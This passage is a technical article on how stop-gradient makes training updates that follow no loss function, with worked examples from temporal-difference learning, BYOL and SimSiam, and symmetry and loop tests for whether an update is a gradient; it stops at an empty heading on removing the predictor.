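# Stop-gradient training and updates that follow no loss function

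## What does stop-gradient do to a training update?

Stop-gradient is an operation in machine-learning software that leaves a number unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when computing derivatives. Programmers mostly use it when a model learns to match a target that the model itself helps to produce. They want training to move the prediction toward the target, not the reverse. The technique is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images or video.

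Stop-gradient also has a less familiar side effect. The formula in the code still looks like a quantity that training minimizes, but in general the updates do not minimize it, and often there is no quantity that they descend. Some of these formulas have a minimum that is very easy to reach, such as a network that ignores its input. Whether the trained model ends up near that minimum depends on the updates.

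### Gradient descent and its flow

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which one can stack into a single vector θ. A loss L(θ) scores how badly the network does on its training data, lower being better. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the partial derivatives of the loss, one per parameter, and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

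θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, a small positive number. Real training computes each step from a random handful of examples, so the steps are noisy. The update field is the average direction of these steps at each value of θ. For plain gradient descent, it is −∇L(θ).

If η shrinks toward zero, the sequence of jumps becomes a smooth path that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Mathematicians call this a flow, and it is easier to reason about than the jumps. By the chain rule, the loss changes along the path at the rate

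dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²

which is never positive, and is zero only where the gradient vanishes. So the loss falls for as long as the parameters move, and the path can't return to a point it has left, because the loss there would have to be both lower than before and the same as before. (Nothing here guarantees that the path reaches the lowest point of L. It can come to rest in a local dip.) The usual habit of reading a loss as a description of where training is headed leans on this one line of calculus.

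### Same number, different derivative

In JAX, a Python library that differentiates code automatically, the function `stop_gradient`, written sg here, returns its input unchanged, but JAX treats the result as a constant when differentiating. So sg(x) equals x but has derivative zero. An ordinary function that equals x everywhere has slope 1, so sg is better thought of as an instruction to the differentiator. At x = 3, x² and sg(x)² both equal 9, but the derivative of x² is 6 and the derivative of sg(x)² is 0.

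A stop-gradient is sometimes harmless. The softmax function in JAX, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, first subtracts the largest score from all of them, with a stop-gradient on the subtracted value to save computation. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the derivative through the blocked path is zero anyway.

The trouble starts when the blocked path did carry one. Take a single parameter θ, a prediction equal to θ, and a target equal to 2θ, and compare

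(θ − 2θ)² and (θ − sg(2θ))².

Both expressions equal θ² for every θ. This is the nominal loss, the value the formula gives when one ignores the stop-gradient. The derivative of the first is 2(θ − 2θ)(1 − 2) = 2θ, while the derivative of the second has the opposite sign, 2(θ − 2θ) = −2θ. Starting from θ = 1 with η = 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves θ to 0.8, then 0.64, and converges to the minimum at zero. The stop-gradient version moves θ to 1.2, then 1.44, and θ keeps growing without limit, while the nominal loss rises from 1 to 1.44 to about 2.07. Each update moves the prediction toward the target, but the gap never closes because the target is always twice the prediction.

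A derivative that holds the target constant, although the target depends on the parameters, is a semi-gradient. To see what it leaves out in general, write the loss with two slots, F(a, b), where a feeds the prediction and b feeds the target. The nominal loss is F(θ, θ), and its full gradient is ∇ₐF + ∇ᵦF, with both slots set to θ. The semi-gradient is ∇ₐF alone. If the parameters flow along −∇ₐF, the nominal loss changes at the rate

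−‖∇ₐF‖² − ∇ₐF · ∇ᵦF

The first term can only lower the loss, but the second can raise or lower it. In the example, the first term is −4θ² and the second is +8θ², so the nominal loss rises at the rate 4θ².

The one-parameter example is still gradient descent on a loss, though not one that anyone wrote down. The semi-gradient −2θ is the derivative of −θ², so training descends −θ². Such a loss always exists for a continuous semi-gradient with one parameter, because every continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative, but it generally doesn't exist with two or more. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) gives a recent example from flow maps, which are generative networks that learn to jump along a path from noise to data. Their semi-gradients are not the gradient of any objective, and such updates could in principle loop forever.

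### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning met the problem long before image models did. Suppose a program moves through a series of states, collecting rewards, and keeps an estimate v(s) of the total reward to expect from state s onward. It could wait to see how much reward actually arrives, but that is slow. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the next estimate as a stand-in. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the target for v(s) is r + γv(s′), where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simplest version, TD(0), changes the parameters in proportion to

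Δθ = [r + γv(s′) − v(s)] ∇v(s)

The term in brackets is the difference between the target and the estimate. The update differentiates only v(s), even though the target also depends on θ through v(s′).

A tutorial page, JAX's *Higher-order derivatives*, has a worked example with no discounting (γ = 1). The value estimate is the dot product of θ with a list of three features of the state. The parameters are θ = (0.1, −0.1, 0), the earlier state has features (1, 2, −1), the later state has features (2, 1, 0), and the reward is 1. The earlier estimate is therefore −0.1, the later one is 0.1, and the target is 1.1, which leaves a gap of 1.2. With stop-gradient around the target, the update is 1.2 times the earlier state's features, or (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without it, descending the squared gap gives (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which moves the first parameter in the opposite direction. A single step of size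 0.1 has these effects:

| | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | −0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| With stop-gradient | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Without it | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The full gradient closes more of the gap, partly by lowering the estimate for the later state, even though the observed move gave no evidence that this state was worse than expected. The semi-gradient raises the earlier estimate toward the target. The later estimate also rises, but only because the two states share features, and this rise moves the target away from the earlier estimate. The tutorial says of the TD(0) formula, "This update is not the gradient of any loss function."

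Dropping half the gradient also has a practical advantage. When the next state is random, an unbiased estimate of the full gradient needs two independent samples of what follows the same state and action, as *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) explains, and a program acting in the world can rarely go back to get the second one. The paper also describes the update as freezing a copy θ′ of the parameters inside the target, taking one gradient step on the resulting loss, and then overwriting θ′ with the new θ. Each step is then gradient descent on a loss that changes once the step is over. Some variants update the copy more slowly. Deep Q-learning, which applies the idea to neural networks, refreshes it only every so many steps, and other algorithms let θ′ trail behind θ as a moving average. With or without a slowed copy, the guarantee from the flow argument no longer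 holds, and TD learning diverges in some settings.

### BYOL and SimSiam

Self-supervised image learning reached nearly the same construction from a different starting point. Each photograph is cropped, flipped and recoloured at random to make two views. An encoder, the network that training is meant to produce, maps each view to a vector called its representation. Training pushes the two representations to agree, in the hope that what survives the cropping and recolouring is the picture's content. A second, smaller network, the predictor, uses one view's representation to predict the other's. The branch that produces the representation to be predicted is called the target branch, and no gradient flows through it.

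The idea behind BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), came from an experiment in which Grill, Strub and colleagues froze a randomly initialized network and trained a second network to predict its outputs. A linear classifier reached 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of image, using the random network's representations, and 18.8% using the second network's. The target in that experiment is constant, so the training is ordinary gradient descent and a stop-gradient would change nothing. BYOL repeats this process continuously and uses the improved network to supply the next targets, so the target starts to depend on what training has done.

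It does so with a second encoder whose parameters ξ follow those of the first by a moving average:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

The weight τ starts at 0.996, which averages over roughly the last 250 steps, and rises to 1 by the end of training. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the target after scaling both to length 1. Gradient steps change only θ, which here includes the predictor's parameters. Grill and colleagues noted that ξ does not move downhill on this loss, and conjectured that no loss exists for which the joint updates to θ and ξ are gradient descent. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved this conjecture for the squared-error form of the method in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*.

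SimSiam is the stripped-down relative. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the moving average and used one encoder f on both sides. With views x₁ and x₂, representations z₁ = f(x₁) and z₂ = f(x₂), and predictions p₁ = h(z₁) and p₂ = h(z₂) from the predictor h, the loss is

−½ cos(p₁, sg(z₂)) − ½ cos(p₂, sg(z₁))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each view takes a turn as the target, so the encoder does receive a gradient from both, but only ever from the prediction side. The minimum of this expression is −1. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so BYOL's loss measures the same disagreement on a scale that bottoms out at zero.

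### The constant solution

Suppose the encoder outputs the same nonzero vector c for every image. If the predictor maps c to c, every prediction equals its target and the squared distance is zero, so this is a global minimum of the nominal loss. But the representations are useless, because a classifier that uses them gets the same input for a cat and a truck. This state is called collapse. In a milder version, dimensional collapse, the outputs still vary but only within a few dimensions. TD learning is partly protected from collapse because its targets include observed rewards, which come from outside the network. In BYOL and SimSiam, both the prediction and the target come from the network, and the loss measures only how closely they agree.

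Chen and He tested how easily training finds the constant solution by removing only the stop-gradient from SimSiam. The loss quickly reached its minimum of −1, and ImageNet accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand categories, compared with 67.7% with the stop-gradient. They note that chance accuracy alone doesn't prove collapse, because a run that diverges can score the same, so they also measured how much the outputs varied from image to image. The spread dropped to zero without the stop-gradient, but with it stayed near the value expected of vectors scattered evenly in all directions. The result still holds for newer designs. In an ablation from *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), two image models fell to near-chance accuracy when both the moving average and the stop-gradient were removed.

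Stop-gradient does not prevent collapse by itself, though. Removing the predictor from SimSiam makes p₁ = z₁ and p₂ = z₂. The first half of the loss then supplies the derivative through z₁, the second half supplies the derivative through z₂, and they add up to exactly half the full gradient of −cos(z₁, z₂). The update is therefore gradient descent on the nominal loss, with a factor of ½ that doubling the step size would undo, and training collapses, again with 0.1% accuracy. Whether an update is a gradient depends on the whole update and can't be determined by counting the stop-gradients in the code.

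Blocked targets are still widely used. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a video encoder of about a billion parameters with stop-gradient and a moving-average target. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) extended that method, and *MJEPA* (2026) applies both techniques to combined sound and video. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) and *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) instead let gradients flow through both branches and rule out the constant solution by adding a penalty that grows when the outputs are not spread evenly in all directions.

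Whether a design uses stop-gradient affects how well its training loss indicates the quality of the encoder. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues V-JEPA 2.1's training on surgical video, warns that the pretraining loss can fall without any improvement in the features, so only outside tests of the encoder are informative. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) describes a design that needs no stop-gradient because the target network is frozen before the main training begins. In that design, the loss closely tracks the encoder's later accuracy.

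## How can one tell whether an update is the gradient of some loss?

The complaint that a training method "has no loss" can mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The update is not minus the gradient of the nominal loss.
2. The update is not minus the gradient of any function at all.
3. No function falls along every path that the update produces.

It is easy to mistake a proof of one of these claims for a proof of the next. The earlier one-parameter example descends −θ², not its nominal loss θ², so it satisfies the first claim but not the second.

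An update can also be the gradient of nothing while some function falls the whole way along its paths. Let two parameters x and y move at the rates

dx/dt = −x − y, dy/dt = x − y

The parameters spiral in to the origin. No function has this update as its gradient, which the test below confirms in one line. But x² + y² falls at the rate 2(x² + y²), so it is a Lyapunov function, meaning one that falls along every path until the parameters come to rest. If the −x is removed from the first rate and the −y from the second, the parameters move in a circle and return to where they started. No function can fall all the way around a circle, so the third claim also holds.

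A proof that an update is not a gradient therefore removes the usual guarantee of progress, but it doesn't show that progress fails.

### The symmetry test

The update field v(θ) is conservative if v = −∇Φ everywhere for a single scalar function Φ. The term comes from physics, where gravity is a conservative force and Φ is potential energy. In training, Φ is a loss that the updates descend, even if nobody defined it explicitly.

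One can test for Φ without finding it. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of v, with entries

Jᵢⱼ = ∂vᵢ/∂θⱼ

so that Jᵢⱼ measures how much a nudge to parameter j changes the update to parameter i. If v = −∇Φ, then Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ are both minus a second derivative of Φ, taken once in θᵢ and once in θⱼ, but in opposite orders. When the second derivatives are continuous the order makes no difference, so Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ. Every smooth conservative field passes this symmetry test, and a field that fails it for one pair of parameters at one value of θ has no smooth loss. For the spiral above, J₁₂ = −1 and J₂₁ = 1.

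The test also proves the JAX tutorial's remark that the TD(0) update is not the gradient of any loss function. With a linear value estimate, an earlier state with features φ and a later state with features φ′, the update for one transition has

Jᵢⱼ = φᵢ(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ)

The tutorial's features are (1, 2, −1) and (2, 1, 0), with γ = 1. That gives J₁₂ = 1 × (1 − 2) = −1 and J₂₁ = 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. Karmakar (2020), in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*, makes the same argument for linear TD(0) in general.

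For a two-slot loss F(a, b) with b blocked, the derivative matrix of the update −∇ₐF(θ, θ) has two parts:

Jᵢⱼ = −∂²F/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ − ∂²F/∂aᵢ∂bⱼ

The first part is always symmetric, so J is symmetric only when the second part is too. The second part describes how the update changes when the target moves. There are some simple exceptions in which a stop-gradient update is still the gradient of a loss. If the target does not depend on the parameters, the second part is zero and training is ordinary gradient descent. For example, in TD learning with a discount of zero, the target is the observed reward and the method becomes ordinary regression. If there is only one parameter, J is a single number and can't be asymmetric. In SimSiam without its predictor, swapping a and b leaves F unchanged, which makes the second part symmetric. This agrees with the earlier finding that its update is half the full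 gradient.

The same reasoning works when we treat training as changing the model itself rather than its list of parameters. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* does this for losses that pull a model f toward a blocked target T(f). The update is T(f) − f, so whether it passes the test depends only on the derivative of T. To show that four losses for flow maps fail, the paper needs only one model per loss and two directions of change for which the two sides differ, and simple polynomials are enough. All four losses still converge to the correct flow map in the idealized setting that the paper analyses.

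An update can fail to be the gradient of any loss even without a stop-gradient. The program UMAP draws high-dimensional data as a flat map by pulling some pairs of points together and pushing others apart. According to *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), its average update is not the gradient of any objective function. The push on point i away from point j is scaled by i's weight, and the push on j away from i by j's weight, so J is asymmetric when the weights differ. The paper's remedy is to move both points whenever UMAP picks a pair to push apart.

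*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives another case from evolution strategies. These methods perturb a model's weights at random and move toward the perturbations that score well. If the perturbations are low-rank matrices, the averaging shrinks some directions more than others. In the paper's example, the score is cos(w₁ + 2w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are two of the weights, so its gradient points along (1, 2). When the noise variance equals the rank, the average update points along (0.5, 0.4). Up to a common factor, J₁₂ is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and J₂₁ is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the average update is not the gradient of any loss.

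### From symmetry back to a loss

The converse needs a condition on the domain, the set of parameter values on which the field exists. If J is symmetric at every point of a domain without holes, then a loss exists. When the domain is the whole space, one can build the loss by adding up the field along the straight line from the origin to θ:

Φ(θ) = −∫₀¹ v(sθ)·θ ds

To check this, differentiate with respect to θᵢ. The result is

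−∂Φ/∂θᵢ = ∫₀¹ [vᵢ(sθ) + s Σⱼ θⱼ Jⱼᵢ(sθ)] ds

Because J is symmetric, we can replace Jⱼᵢ with Jᵢⱼ. The bracket is then the derivative of s·vᵢ(sθ) with respect to s, so the integral is vᵢ(θ), as required. *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (Franz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) proves both directions of the test this way.

If the parameter space has a hole, an update can have a symmetric derivative matrix J everywhere it is defined and still not be the gradient of any loss. For example, the field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) is undefined at the origin and has a symmetric J everywhere else, but it drives the parameters in circles around the origin. This exception doesn't affect most training. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that a symmetric J is enough if the parameters can take any real values, given the usual smoothness. Real training moves in finite steps, so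 it strays a little from the smooth flow. According to the paper, the main correction for step size is itself the gradient of some function when J is symmetric, but generally not otherwise.

An equivalent test, which doesn't use J, is whether the work done by v around every closed loop in parameter space is zero. To compute the work, a term from physics, one divides a path into short stretches, multiplies the length of each by the component of v in the direction of travel, and adds up the results. If v = −∇Φ, the work along any path is Φ at the start minus Φ at the end, which is zero for a closed loop. Conversely, if the work around every closed loop is zero, the work from a fixed starting point to θ is the same along every path, and minus that work serves as Φ.

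This loop test also works on domains with holes (the field just mentioned does 2π of work on each anticlockwise lap of the origin), and it requires v only to be continuous, not differentiable. The tabular Q-learning update, for example, is continuous but has kinks, because its target takes the highest of several estimates.

The two tests coincide on a very small square. If the path runs forward along parameter i, forward along parameter j, back along i, and back along j, the work is approximately the square's area times Jⱼᵢ − Jᵢⱼ.

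### Stretching and turning

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

J = S + A, S = ½(J + Jᵀ), A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

where Jᵀ is the transpose. A field passes the symmetry test exactly when A is zero everywhere.

To see what each part does, start two training runs at θ and θ + δ, with δ very small. The gap between them changes at the rate dδ/dt = Jδ, so its squared length changes at the rate

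d‖δ‖²/dt = 2δᵀJδ = 2δᵀSδ

The antisymmetric part drops out because δᵀAδ is zero for every δ. In other words, Aδ is always at right angles to δ. At each instant, then, only S can bring the two runs closer or push them apart, and A turns the gap without changing its length. (S can turn the gap too, if it stretches some directions more than others.)

A still affects where training ends up, because over time it turns the gap into directions where S has a different effect. Take J with rows (1, −2) and (2, −3). Its symmetric part S is diagonal with entries 1 and −3. On its own, S would push x away from zero and pull y toward zero, so almost every path would run off to infinity. With A included, every path converges to the origin, because A turns points out of the x direction before they get far and into the y direction, where they shrink faster than they grew.

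### TD learning on three states

A small example shows all of this at once. Suppose a program visits three states in the order 1, 2, 3, 1 and so on forever, with a discount of 0.9. Tabular TD keeps a separate value estimate for each state, so the parameters are just the estimates θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. If the program collects reward rᵢ on leaving state i, and each state counts for a third of the updates, the average update is

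v₁ = ⅓(r₁ + 0.9θ₂ − θ₁)

v₂ = ⅓(r₂ + 0.9θ₃ − θ₂)

v₃ = ⅓(r₃ + 0.9θ₁ − θ₃)

For comparison, a random walk on the same states moves from each state to either of the other two with probability ½. Each entry below is the change in the row's update when the column's estimate rises by 1.

| | Cycle: θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | Random walk: θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | −0.33 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
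| v₂ | 0 | −0.33 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| v₃ | 0.3 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.33 |

In the cycle, raising the estimate for state 2 raises the target for state 1, so entry (1,2) is 0.3. Raising the estimate for state 1 has no effect on the update for state 2, so entry (2,1) is 0. If the update were the gradient of a loss, both entries would equal the same second derivative. They differ, so no such loss exists.

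The loop test also shows that the update is not the gradient of any loss. The rewards can be set to zero, since constant terms do no net work around a loop. With θ₃ held at 0, suppose (θ₁, θ₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0). The work on the four sides is −1/6, −1/6, 1/6 − 0.3 and 1/6, which adds up to −0.3. In the opposite direction the total is +0.3, so a loss would have to drop by 0.3 on every lap in that direction, even though it must have the same value each time the parameters return to the same point.

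Even so, the cycle trains well. The symmetric part of its matrix has −0.33 on the diagonal and 0.15 everywhere else, the same as the random walk's matrix. This part shrinks the error in every direction, so the distance to the solution always falls. The antisymmetric part rotates the differences among the three estimates at about 0.26 radians per unit of time, while those differences decay at a rate of about 0.48. They shrink by a factor of more than 100,000 during one full turn, so the rotation would not be noticeable in the estimates.

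Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, introduce the term "gradient splitting" for a linear update whose matrix has the same symmetric part as that of a true gradient with the same solution. The two updates can point in different directions, but they have equal components along the straight line to the solution, so much of the standard theory of gradient descent also applies to gradient splittings.

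The random walk's matrix is symmetric, so there a loss does exist:

Φ = ⅙(θ₁² + θ₂² + θ₃²) − 0.15(θ₁θ₂ + θ₁θ₃ + θ₂θ₃) − ⅓(r₁θ₁ + r₂θ₂ + r₃θ₃)

where rᵢ is now the average reward on leaving state i. This is not the nominal loss. Half the average squared TD error has second derivatives of about 0.60 on the diagonal and −0.3 off it, whereas Φ has 0.33 and −0.15, so the two are not even multiples of each other. TD on the random walk is gradient descent, but on a loss that nobody typed in. What makes the difference is that the walk goes from i to j as often as from j to i, a property called reversibility.

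In the random walk example, each individual update fails the test, although the average update passes. A single transition, say from state 1 to state 2, updates only θ₁, and its derivative matrix has 0.9 in entry (1,2) and 0 in entry (2,1). So the one-transition argument for linear TD(0) does not settle whether the average update is the gradient of a loss. Liu and Olshevsky write that the matrix of the average update is non-symmetric "in some cases". Lee and He write that the stochastic update corresponds to no objective function, which is true of the single step but can be false of the average.

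### A stop-gradient loss for any field

One might hope that the form of a stop-gradient loss limits how badly the update can behave. After all, it is usually a squared distance, which is never negative, and each step moves the prediction toward the target. It puts no limit at all. Choose any field v and write

L(θ) = ½‖θ − sg(θ + v(θ))‖²

With the target held constant, the derivative is θ − (θ + v(θ)) = −v(θ), so a descent step of size η is

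θ ← θ + ηv(θ)

Training moves the parameters with velocity v(θ), whatever v is. The nominal loss is ½‖v(θ)‖², half the squared speed of the parameters. It is zero exactly where the parameters are at rest, but it does not indicate whether training moves nearby parameters toward such a point or away from it.

In two dimensions, v could be −θ, θ, or θ rotated by 90 degrees. All three choices give the same nominal loss, ½‖θ‖², so its plot over parameter space is identical in each case, with a single minimum at the origin. Training converges to the minimum with the first choice and diverges with the second. With the third, the continuous-time flow circles the origin forever at constant loss, but actual steps of size 0.1 drift outward and increase the nominal loss by 1% per step.

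Franz and colleagues note this generality for a loss of the same form on the outputs of an image generator. There, the field acts on the outputs and reaches the parameters only through the network, as the update formula in *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (He, Khangaonkar and colleagues, 2026) shows. The network's architecture therefore limits how the parameters can move, and the stop-gradient loss adds no further limit.

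### Measuring asymmetry in a large network

For a network with a billion parameters, J has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, but software can multiply J by a vector without building the matrix. A Jacobian-vector product takes a direction u and returns Ju, the rate at which the update v(θ) changes as the parameters move along u. A vector-Jacobian product returns uᵀJ, which has the same entries as Jᵀu. Backpropagation computes it as the gradient of u·v(θ) with u held fixed. If J is symmetric, the two products have the same entries for every u.

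In the three-state cycle, take u = (1, 0, 0). Then Ju is the first column of J, (−0.33, 0, 0.3), and Jᵀu is the first row, (−0.33, 0.3, 0). These vectors differ, so this one direction is enough to show that J is not symmetric.

One can estimate the size of the disagreement by averaging ‖Ju − Jᵀu‖² over many random vectors u, with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average approaches the sum of (Jᵢⱼ − Jⱼᵢ)² over all i and j. This method uses Hutchinson's trace estimator, and *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) describes it for the antisymmetric part of a network's Jacobian. Dividing the sum by four times the sum of the squared entries of J gives the share of J's squared size that lies in its antisymmetric part, a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.22 for the cycle and 0 for the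 random walk.

Three things can spoil the measurement on a stop-gradient method:

- Software that differentiates the update a second time will normally still obey the stop-gradient. It then returns only the part of J that is always symmetric, and every method passes. One has to write the update as an ordinary function of prediction parameters and target parameters, set the two equal, and only then differentiate, or else compare actual updates at two nearby settings of the parameters.
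- Random batches add asymmetry of their own, as the single transitions of the random walk do. Squaring the disagreement from one batch therefore overstates the average field's asymmetry. Taking the dot product of Ju − Jᵀu from two independent batches, with the same u, removes this bias.
- Optimizers that give parameters different step sizes can break the symmetry of an ordinary gradient. If Φ = ½x² + ½y² + ½xy and x moves at twice the normal rate, then J₁₂ = −1 and J₂₁ = −½, although Φ still falls on every path. It is better to run the test on the raw update, before the optimizer rescales it.

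The published measurements come from a related problem, training score networks. A score network takes a noisy data point and outputs the direction in which the data become more probable. The true direction is a gradient with respect to the data point, so any asymmetry is an error of the network. In *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained unconstrained score networks on two-dimensional toy data and found an average asymmetry score of 0.0014 on a set of eight Gaussian clusters and 0.082 on a set of spirals. They also built a conservative and a non-conservative field by hand, with equal error. The non-conservative field needed more steps to carry points to their destination because part of its motion was sideways. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) applies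 the random-vector estimate to score networks for the standard image datasets CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so the method is practical well beyond toy data.

In all of these cases, J contains derivatives with respect to a network's input. For BYOL or SimSiam, the relevant derivatives are with respect to the parameters, so one can't infer the size of their asymmetry from an asymmetry of 0.08 in a score network.

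## Is the update used by BYOL and SimSiam the gradient of any loss?

Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL's joint updates are not gradient descent on any loss. They compared the method to GANs, image generators that train two networks against each other with no single loss that both minimize. If the conjecture is right, BYOL is not guaranteed to approach a minimum of its nominal loss, so the existence of a constant solution that minimizes this loss is not by itself a reason to expect collapse.

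In their proof, Ponce and colleagues (ICLR 2026) apply the symmetry test to the parameters of the encoder and the predictor. The calculation takes a few lines. Most of the work is in ruling out data for which the update happens to pass the test.

### The cross derivatives

Write x and y for the two views of an image. The encoder f has parameters θ and the predictor g has parameters ψ. The prediction is u = g(f(x)), the target is t = f(y), and the loss is ½‖u − sg(t)‖². (The proof also allows weight decay, a steady pull of every parameter toward zero. It drops out of every cross derivative, so the formulas here omit it.) On average over images and views, the parameters move at the rates

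dθᵢ/dt = −E[(u − t) · ∂u/∂θᵢ]

dψⱼ/dt = −E[(u − t) · ∂u/∂ψⱼ]

where E is the average. The predictor's update is the true gradient of the nominal loss, because the target doesn't depend on ψ. Only the encoder's update is a semi-gradient.

We differentiate each rate with respect to the other parameter, treating the target as a function of θ because changing θᵢ changes the next target.

∂(dθᵢ/dt)/∂ψⱼ = −E[∂u/∂θᵢ · ∂u/∂ψⱼ + (u − t) · ∂²u/∂θᵢ∂ψⱼ]

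∂(dψⱼ/dt)/∂θᵢ = −E[(∂u/∂θᵢ − ∂t/∂θᵢ) · ∂u/∂ψⱼ + (u − t) · ∂²u/∂θᵢ∂ψⱼ]

Every term in the upper line also appears in the lower one. Subtracting the upper from the lower leaves

E[∂t/∂θᵢ · ∂u/∂ψⱼ]

or, for all pairs of parameters at once, E[J_θ f(y)ᵀ J_ψ g(f(x))], where J_θ f and J_ψ g are the matrices of derivatives of the two networks' outputs with respect to their own parameters.

A small change to encoder parameter i shifts the target, and a small change to predictor parameter j shifts the prediction. The remainder is the average dot product of these two shifts. It arises because changing the encoder moves the target that the predictor is learning to match, but changing the predictor does not move the target. For the update to be a gradient, the encoder's influence on the predictor's update would have to equal the predictor's influence on the encoder's update.

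### Data for which the test passes

According to the theorem, the updates are "not, in general," a gradient. The qualifier is needed because the remainder is an average whose positive and negative contributions could cancel exactly for some data. Ponce and colleagues show that such data are exceptional, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change destroys the cancellation.

They assume that both networks are smooth, that neither is zero for every input and parameter setting, and that both end in a linear layer, a matrix applied to the features from the layer before. Changing the encoder's last matrix can shift the target in any direction, unless the features of y are all zero. Changing the predictor's last matrix can likewise shift the prediction in any direction, unless the features it multiplies are all zero. The two changes can therefore be chosen so that both shifts point the same way,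 which makes their dot product positive. So at some setting of the parameters, at least one pair of inputs (x₀, y₀) makes a nonzero contribution of its own. By continuity, neighbouring pairs contribute nearly the same amount.

If the average over the original data is zero, we can replace a small fraction ε of the data with pairs from the neighbourhood of (x₀, y₀). The new average is then ε times something nonzero, so the test fails however small ε is.

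This shows that the exceptions are fragile, but it doesn't rule out that a real dataset is one of them. The added pairs also don't have to look like two crops of one photograph. Still, two special cases suggest that these limitations matter little in practice.

One is the linear case, f(x) = Ax and g(z) = Bz, where Ponce and colleagues reduce the condition to A E[xyᵀ] = 0. For a loss to exist on a whole region of parameter space, this has to hold for every A in the region, and that forces E[xyᵀ] = 0. For inputs with mean zero, this means that no coordinate of one view may correlate with any coordinate of the other. Two crops of the same picture are correlated by design. (If they weren't, the target would drop out of the average update, and training would simply descend ½E‖BAx‖², which penalizes any output other than zero.)

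In the other example, the encoder and predictor each end by adding a trainable constant, or bias, to every output. A small change to the encoder's first bias shifts the target along the first coordinate, and the same change to the predictor's first bias shifts the prediction equally along that coordinate. The remainder for that pair of parameters is exactly 1 for any data, so with such biases and a squared-error loss, the update is never the gradient of any loss.

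### A model with two weights

Let each input be a single number. The encoder multiplies it by a weight w, and the predictor multiplies the result by a weight p, so the loss is ½(pwx − sg(wy))². Two averages describe the data:

ρ = E[x²], τ = E[xy]

(This τ has nothing to do with the averaging weight in BYOL's own notation.) Take both views to have the same distribution, with τ positive. Then τ is at most ρ, and ρ − τ is half the mean squared difference between the views. The two updates are

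dw/dt = pw(τ − ρp)

dp/dt = w²(τ − ρp)

and both vanish where w = 0 or p = τ/ρ. The cross derivatives are

∂(dw/dt)/∂p = w(τ − 2ρp)

∂(dp/dt)/∂w = 2w(τ − ρp)

They differ by τw, which agrees with the general formula. The target wy has derivative y with respect to w, the prediction pwx has derivative wx with respect to p, and the average of the product of these two derivatives is τw.

At ρ = 1, τ = 0.8, w = 1 and p = 0.5, the encoder weight grows at a rate of 0.15 and the predictor weight at 0.3. The cross derivatives are −0.2 and 0.6, a gap of 0.8. The asymmetry score, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.22 at this point, about the same as for TD learning on the three-state cycle. The asymmetry is therefore not negligible here, although the gap closes as w approaches zero.

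The loop test also shows that the update is not the gradient of any loss. When (w, p) moves around the rectangle from (1, 0) to (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 1) and back, the work along the four sides is 0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.3. The total is 1.2, but it would be zero for the gradient of a loss.

Giving the two weights different step sizes does not make the update a gradient. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, give the predictor its own learning rate in a linear model of BYOL. If we multiply dw/dt by a constant a and dp/dt by a constant b, symmetry requires a(τ − 2ρp) = 2b(τ − ρp) for every p. Setting p = 0 gives a = 2b, while matching the terms in p gives a = b, so no positive a and b satisfy both. Some other quantity can still fall during training, and in this model the predictor's distance from τ/ρ never increases.

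Removing the stop-gradient does produce a gradient, with a very different result. The nominal loss is ½w²(ρp² − 2τp + ρ), and descending it gives

dw/dt = −w(ρp² − 2τp + ρ)

At the same point as before, w now shrinks at a rate of 0.45 instead of growing at 0.15. The bracket is positive for every p as long as the views are not identical, so w shrinks to zero. Tian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear networks of any size, assuming the shrinkage rate stays above a positive constant. Ponce and colleagues avoid that assumption by using weight decay.

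### Removing the predictor

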